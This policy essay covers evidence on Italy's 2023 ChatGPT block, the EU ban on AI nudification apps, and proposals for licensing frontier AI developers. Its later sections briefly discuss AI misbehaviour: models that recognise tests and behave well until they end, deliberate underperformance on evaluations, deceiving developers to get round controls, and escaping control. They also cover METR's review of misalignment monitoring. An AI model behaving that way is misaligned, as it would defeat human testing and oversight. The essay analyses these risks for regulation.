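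The two economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and the 50% fall is no longer their main result. The new paper covers over 36,000 users and finds no significant change in Italians' output overall. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the share of days on which they produced something rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

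Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix. That is plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023. But in their data, beginners also spent about 16% more hours active on GitHub during the block, so some of the extra output may have come from extra time. The increase in output is only marginally significant, at best, after they correct for testing many outcomes. The increase in accepted code holds up better.

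Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it, and matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Italians' output, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over the whole block, then returned to normal when ChatGPT did. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and showed no significant change among the rest.

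| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the block studied | Five working days | Four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall result | Half as many releases for two days, among users listing an organisation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
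| Result by experience | Clearest fall among accounts opened before 2016 | Newer users produced more | Newest users produced 15.2% less |

The length of the studies can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues find a large fall in the same week that Kreitmeir and Raschky find none. The two teams used different comparison countries and different measures of output and experience, but it isn't clear which of these differences matters. Bonabi and colleagues' estimate is probably the better guide to the average loss. They had eight weeks of data from before the block, rather than four days, and could check that Italians had been following the same trend as people in the comparison countries. Even so, the true loss could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

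Some of their other results are harder to accept. They report that access to ChatGPT raised "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But that figure compares the weeks after the block with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not significantly change during the block. They also treat the first week of the block as the least affected by VPNs, although searches for VPNs jumped that week.

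None of these studies measured whether the order improved Italians' privacy, which was its purpose. A 6% loss for a month is a real harm to programmers, but whether the order was justified depends on its benefits, which no one has estimated.

### ChatGPT in science where OpenAI doesn't offer it

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In the early months, users needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country to open an account. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists in those three countries from using it.

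The researchers could not see who had an account, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. It beat two commercial detectors, including on a small set of papers whose authors had declared using AI. It also wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

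By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access. Over the whole period to March 2024, after adjusting for subject and month, the rate in biology and medicine was 7.9 percentage points higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. In a set of mostly math and physics papers, it was 2.2 points higher.

Over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the study mostly compares China with everywhere else and doesn't show that the restriction raised use. Chinese scientists have strong reasons to want help with written English, and might have used ChatGPT even more if OpenAI had let them. If, to invent a figure, 30% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT use with no restriction, then the restriction cut use by about a quarter, even though Chinese scientists still used ChatGPT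 twice as much as scientists elsewhere.

To address this objection, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. This is a fairer comparison, but Chinese and Korean scientists may differ in many other ways, including how much pressure they face to publish. OpenAI had also never served China, so there was no earlier period of access to compare with, unlike in Italy.

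The researchers also found no significant gap in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major rival. This is weak evidence, because in biology the classifier flagged barely more papers in those weeks than it had wrongly flagged before ChatGPT existed. Later, it could also have flagged text written with other chatbots. It would also miss scientists who used ChatGPT for coding but wrote their own abstracts, and they may be more common in countries with access.

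The study shows that the restriction fell far short of stopping use. Scientists may be harder to restrict than most people, though, since they are probably better at finding workarounds and gain more from writing in English.

### Blocks since 2023

Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had few other chatbots to turn to. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available, but it cost money. To check whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They see no evidence of switching. Switching would produce a difference in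 this direction, but this one is too small to distinguish from chance.

An Italian who lost access to ChatGPT today could switch to a rival chatbot within minutes, so a block on one chatbot would disrupt users less than it did in 2023. Studying it would mainly reveal which supplier they moved to. VPN searches would be a poor measure of the response, because most people wouldn't need a VPN. Whether the block reduced harm would depend on whether the rival was safer than ChatGPT, much as the effect of India's ban depends on how much worse offshore gambling sites are than the legal ones were.

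In China, local suppliers quickly offered alternatives to AI services that people couldn't access. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public at the end of August 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking of developers in countries it doesn't serve, and Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies offered free usage to those who switched. Anthropic went further in September 2025, refusing service to majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, but those companies can now buy from Chinese labs instead.

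Governments have continued to block particular chatbots, usually for a short time. In February 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator urged it to, though people who already had the app could still use it. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. As in Italy, regulators used temporary blocks to get changes from companies that wanted to come back.

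That approach fails if the company doesn't think it has to answer to the regulator. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, as it had ordered OpenAI to do two years earlier, but this time the two sides did not quickly agree on conditions. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so an order against the company doesn't remove the copies that other people run.

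## The EU ban on apps that create sexual images without consent

Italy's order against ChatGPT cut off every use of the chatbot. A much narrower European Union ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers realistic sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and leaves the underlying image models on the market.

The ban mainly targets nudification apps. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, cites a survey for UNICEF that estimated 1.2 million child victims across 11 countries, including one child in 25 in some of them.

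### What the law forbids

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexual activity. Such material is lawful only if the person explicitly consents to it, so agreeing to pose for the original photo isn't enough.

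A supplier can break the law by offering either a system whose purpose is to make this material or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that and correct misuse. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, refusing requests, filtering the results and acting on reports of abuse. A photo editor that reliably refuses to undress people is therefore lawful, but the same editor without filters may be illegal even if its supplier never intended that use.

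Michael McNamara, an Irish politician who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That is accurate for services built to undress people, but for general image tools the law works more like the conditions of a licence, except that nobody needs permission to launch a tool.

Organisations that use AI systems break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The AI Act generally doesn't cover purely personal use, so a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate would be subject to criminal law instead.

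The law leaves some room for services that make intimate images of consenting people, but those services need a reliable way to collect and prove consent. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, an expert named Semenzin argues that the person who makes an image should have to prove consent. Otherwise, victims would have to prove, after the image was already circulating, that they had refused.

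Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act applies the lower of the two limits, so a nudification business with a turnover of €3 million would risk at most €210,000.

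National authorities share enforcement with the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office generally handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms. Grok, which runs on xAI's own models and is built into the social network X, seems to fit both descriptions. A typical nudification site fits neither, so a national authority would have to pursue it. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

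### The first day

On the morning the ban took effect, two journalists tested it for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy. In October, the sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide, including 6.3 million from the EU. Their main safeguard seemed to be a tick box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent.

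The journalists also gave ten sites a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, and none rejected it because of its content. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only real people. But a tick box can't show that anybody consented, and the journalists couldn't ethically test the sites with a stranger's photo. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real photos donated for testing, or letting regulators see in full how the sites process uploads.

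It is too early to say the ban has failed. Authorities had no power to enforce it before that morning, and investigations take time. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. India's gaming companies closed before their ban took effect because the police could easily have found their managers. Nudification operators usually hide their identities, so they had less reason to close early.

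A better test would compare visits from the EU over the next year with visits from elsewhere. Even that could mislead, because blocked sites can move to new addresses, and researchers who kept counting visits to the same ten addresses might record a fall when customers had only moved. Visitors using VPNs would also disappear from the EU figures. The horseracing federation's count of betting sites had the opposite problem, since it probably exaggerated growth.

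There is also no good baseline. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) gives about 54 million visits a month for its top ten that winter. The figure for October 2026 was 38 million. The lists of sites probably differed, so these totals can't show whether the trade is growing.

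### Where enforcement bites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group based in London, found 181 nudification sites in March 2026. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month, though this probably counts anyone who visited several sites once for each site. The owners of 80% of the sites had hidden their names in the public register of web addresses. ISD could identify only 14 companies, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. Shared features showed that some operators ran several sites, so there were fewer businesses than sites.

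When an authority can't find a site's owner, it can put pressure on the companies the site depends on. American prosecutors pressured the banks of offshore poker sites in the same way. The table combines findings from ISD, Indicator and *Dangerous by Design* by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group.

| Service | How the trade depends on it | What limits enforcement |
|---|---|---|
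| Hosting and delivery | Two companies serve about three-quarters of the 181 sites | Sites can quickly switch provider |
| Search engines | A quarter of visits to the ten biggest sites | Just over half of visits are direct, without a search or link |
| App stores | The apps found had 483 million downloads | People can misuse ordinary photo editors too |
| Advertising | Over 25,000 ads found on Meta's platforms in 2025 | Display ads bring under 3% of visits to the biggest sites |
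| Payments | The names of card and payment firms appear on dozens of sites | Some sites take cryptocurrency, or pass card payments through it |

Hosting looks like the most promising place to act because so few companies are involved. ISD stresses that these companies may not know what their customers are doing, and that they would have to act together and continuously, because a site that lost one provider would look for another. Some users also run open models on their own computers, outside these companies' control.

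On the day the ban took effect, the Commission started by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It asked under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks. These were only requests for information, but the companies have offices in Europe and a lot to lose.

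App stores have shown that they can remove these apps. In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores with terms such as "nudify", and about 40% of the leading results could undress women in photos or show them barely clothed. The stores had run ads for some of these apps and suggested search terms that led to more. The apps had earned over $122 million in total, and 31 had age ratings that allowed minors. After the group reported its findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven. ISD still found such apps in March, but the same searches returned none in June.

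These removals came months before the EU ban applied, so they aren't evidence that it worked, although companies may have anticipated it. The download figure overstates the problem, since it presumably includes many people who wanted an ordinary photo editor. ISD also points out that a search for "undress" won't find apps that use other names.

Grok offers some evidence about safeguards on a general tool. ISD counted over 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and the end of March 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and January 11, around the time xAI limited image editing to paying users. xAI added further safeguards on January 14. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Some users may have moved to nudification sites, and the press coverage that had drawn others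 to try Grok was fading. Still, many people who will type a request under a photo on X probably won't look for a specialised site.

### Lawsuits and a British ban

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, and the city later widened its action to 22. By February 2026 it had served legal papers on eight defendants, settled with two, and expected to win by default against at least three more. By then, 11 of the original 16 sites had shut down, at least in California.

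That is a respectable result for one city, but there is no sign that it shrank the trade. Indicator found that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, while the lawsuit was under way. Chiu wants other authorities to step in. He told Mantzarlis that victims have almost no legal recourse, partly because they can rarely find out which site made an image.

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. A law passed in April also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. ISD found that 163 of the 181 sites it examined seemed to be accessible from Britain on April 1, before that law passed. A later count could show whether the supply ban had any effect.

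### Harm to users and harm to others

The conditions of a gambling licence, such as age checks and self-exclusion, mostly protect the person who uses the product. With nudification, the victim is the person in the photo, who has no account with the service and usually doesn't know about it. Checking the user's age doesn't protect her, and a self-exclusion list would require women to ask the service not to make sexual images of them, which would be hard for a government to defend.

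A fake nude does the same damage whether a supervised company or an anonymous one made it, so a licence would help only if it reduced the total number of images. With the invented numbers in the earlier comparison of a ban and a licence, the licence would raise the total from 100 images to 370 and multiply the harm by 3.7.

The only licence condition that would protect the victim is her genuine consent, and EU law already allows for that case because the ban covers only images made without consent. Gambling also hurts other people, including partners and children, but mostly through the gambler's losses, so limiting those losses helps them too. A licence could not set a similar limit for a nudification service, because the image itself harms the victim.

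An imperfect ban is easier to defend for nudification apps than for gambling. India's gambling ban may have left fewer people gambling but put each of them in more danger, and nobody knows whether total harm fell. If an EU ban sends some users to worse nudification sites, those users may lose money or get malware, but the images they make are no more harmful than before. If a third of users give up, the number of images should fall by roughly a third.

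Harm might fall by less than that, because the people who give up are likely to be casual users. ISD found that many requests in online posts aimed to control, humiliate or punish a woman, sometimes a former partner. One poster wanted pictures of a teacher in order to endanger her job. These posts came largely from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, so they probably overstate how malicious the average user is. But someone who wants revenge will try harder to get round a ban than someone who is curious, and is more likely to spread the image.

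### Vague standards

Critics objected that companies wouldn't know whether they were complying. In an April position paper, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked lawmakers to define exactly when an image editor falls under the ban, exempt open-source developers who take proper precautions, and exclude pictures of people who don't exist. The final law partly met all three requests. According to its introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how a supplier releases its system.

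The law's binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while its introduction accepts safeguards that make them sufficiently less likely. If a company's filters stop 99.9% of a million attempts, 1,000 images still get through, and it isn't clear whether those filters would comply. The guidelines may settle some of this, but companies have to comply before the final version exists.

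The alternative to a vague rule would be a fixed list of technical measures. The list would soon be out of date, and a company could follow it while its product kept making fake nude images of people. The vagueness also matters little for the worst services, because a site that advertises that it undresses people in photos can't plausibly claim to be unsure whether the ban applies to it.

### Lawful images and free speech

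The other objection is that the ban will catch art, satire and images that consenting adults want. According to the law's introduction, the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people that increase nudity or sexual explicitness. Cartoons, physically impossible bodies and nudes of people who don't exist remain legal. A satirist can still draw a naked politician, but can't use AI to make a convincing photograph of one without the politician's consent. That prevents some political expression, but not much, because satire rarely depends on viewers mistaking the image for a real photo.

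This objection is stronger under American law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026, bans technology that adds realistic intimate parts that the original image didn't show. Penalties are $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law is too broad and restricts speech based on its content. In September, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the trial judge had refused to put the law on hold.

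The judge's main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before asking the court to block it, and that it hadn't shown irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But on October 2 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The block doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

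In Europe the bigger risk to lawful images probably comes from cautious companies. A company can be fined for allowing a nude image that the subject didn't agree to, but not for refusing one she did agree to. The cheapest way to comply is to refuse all nudity, so some artists, and some adults who want AI images of themselves, won't be able to make nude images with mainstream tools. That is a real loss, but a small one compared with the harm to a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her.

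## Licensing the developers of the most capable AI models

Unlike a nudification app, a frontier model has thousands of uses, only a few of them dangerous, so some lawmakers want rules for the companies that build these models. The rules range from requiring a company to publish a safety plan to requiring it to get the government's permission before releasing a model, and only the permission requirement is a licence.

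In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out a fuller scheme. It argued for controlling the models as well as their uses because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option.

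Washington then lost interest in licensing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government came to oppose even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and lawmakers settled on the milder idea of published safety frameworks. In these, developers explain which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Licensing returned to the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking.

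### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which a company at the revenue threshold takes in about every 18 hours.

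New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and adds registration with the state, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028.

In all three states, the developer chooses its own tests and decides when to release the model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The states can now fine a company that breaks its published promises, but a company can reduce that risk by promising little.

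The EU AI Act goes further. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and suppliers usually check their own compliance. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also covers general-purpose models. A developer that trains one with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and it acts after release.

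### Federal permission without a licensing law

The United States already has something close to a licence, although Congress never voted for one. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful new model before releasing it to chosen partners. The National Security Agency and other agencies decide which models the order covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, in May, but phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly stopped the ceremony hours before it began, according to Lawfare.

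The order is voluntary and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both from the public. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. The same day, Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI got clearance for a general release about two weeks later.

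Critics on both the left and the right describe this as licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A writer for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted an involuntary licensing regime when the president signed the order, and by late June judged in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the prediction had come true.

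They are right by the first section's test, which asks whether a regulator can refuse. But the government completed the final framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. A sportsbook that loses its licence can read the rule it broke and argue its case in court, which an AI developer can't easily do when the standard is secret and compliance is officially voluntary.

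The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, since no public rule would stop an administration from giving one political party early access to a model and refusing it to the other. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified but developers can use a public threshold to determine whether the government will review their model.

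In September the White House also reached an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

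### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would put federal power over frontier models into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which its sponsor has since revised, relied on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license to examine developers. That version defined a critical safety incident broadly, including theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The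 draft that the bill grew out of, the Great American AI Act, did not include the last of these, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft set penalties of $1 million per violation, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on independent verification organisations. Its main sanction is refusing approval, which would cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine.

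The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

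| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who tests the model | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company, with an outside auditor it hires | None |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | The developer | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts January 2027 | The developer, with yearly audits from 2028 | None |
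| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Can block a model that fails federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Must approve each model first |

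The table ranks the rules by their power over model releases. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest overall, because its evaluators work for the government and it also covers models that companies use only internally.

Whether the government must approve every model before release or only has the power to block models matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, or 30 models a year in total, and the regulator has one team that needs 30 days to examine each model. The team can examine 12 a year. The other 18 reach the public unexamined if the government only has the power to block, and have to wait if it must approve every model. An understaffed agency will therefore face constant pressure to hurry if it must approve models, and will often do nothing if it can only block them.

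The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a plan for a similar federal requirement, argues that requiring developers to pass CAISI's tests would have little force until CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Congress also had narrower proposals. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before sale or face fines of at least $1 million a day (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require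 Kill Switch* (2026)).

### The case for a ban

Many researchers and campaigners think licensing is the wrong tool for the most extreme systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition could in principle be lifted if those conditions were met. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce it, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

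In November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cited warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Two months earlier, Public Citizen had signed an open letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. The two requests are compatible, since a group can want strict rules for today's models and a halt to much stronger ones.

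One argument against licensing is that a capable model, unlike a drug in a trial, may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), add that developers can study only systems too weak to overpower people. Their safety method would then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, with no chance to correct a mistake. If so, the usual remedies of a licence would fail. A state can fine a sportsbook, monitor it and eventually shut it down, but revoking a developer's licence would not stop a system that had already escaped control.

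This argument is convincing for systems that could outwit their testers, but weaker for dangers that an examiner can check directly. Just Security argues that hacking ability is a testable criterion, and less contested than whether a model could help build a biological weapon. An examiner can have a model try to break into a test network and see whether it succeeds. The model could underperform on purpose, but ruling that out is a narrower problem than proving that a superintelligent system will be safe in every situation.

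A ban on superintelligence would need a definition that a court can apply, and officials would have to measure how close each model was to meeting it, which is much the same work that a licence requires. A ban would also delay any medical or scientific benefits such a system could bring. But it might be easier to enforce than a ban on betting, because only a handful of companies can now afford to train a frontier model, while anyone with a phone and some cash can be a bookmaker.

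### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a proposal that falls between a licence and a ban. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity as a measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

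Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually followed, its perplexity is:

exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

Suppose a model gives the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and its square root, a kind of average, is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a single number, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous task to test.

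Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. His most serious objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for succeeding at tasks such as fixing software. The second stage can make a model far more useful, and more dangerous, without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could miss those gains.

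The computing threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but Kaplan's objection doesn't depend on his employer's motives. Perplexity would be a poor sole condition for a licence, but it might still be useful as an early warning, as long as regulators also test directly for dangerous abilities.

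### Access programmes as private licences

AI companies already decide who may use their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations, mostly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers did. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who prove their identity do defensive work that the model might otherwise refuse. OpenAI also has a programme that gives vetted life-science institutions fuller help with biology, and Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its filters on biological questions.

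Such a programme works much like a licence for the customer. The company sets conditions, checks the applicant and can withdraw access. It can restrict only the risky capabilities, so a hospital's security team gets help with attack code while everyone else can still use an ordinary chatbot. It can also see what its customers do with the model, as a sportsbook sees every bet.

The differences between a company's access programme and a public licence matter more if the stakes rise. Rejected applicants have no right of appeal, and a small security firm may find it harder to qualify than a large bank. The company can also relax its rules whenever a competitor offers the same ability with fewer checks. Sportsbooks had similar discretion, and they restricted customers who kept winning but did much less about those who kept losing. AI companies have more reason to exclude attackers than sportsbooks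 had to restrict losing customers, because attackers could do the companies a great deal of harm. Still, a government that wanted to rely on these programmes could write their conditions into a public licence and give rejected applicants a way to complain.

### Can the regulator see enough?

A betting regulator can demand a dated record of every deposit and bet. The important facts about an AI model are harder to record. The best evidence of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting on aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling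 out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for laws that give inspectors access to private records instead of relying on published documents. An evaluator inside Anthropic, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see more but would still be using tests that may miss the danger. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, a verdict of "safe enough" will also become less reliable with each stronger model. For now, examiners have much better grounds for refusing a model that fails a test than for certifying one that passes.

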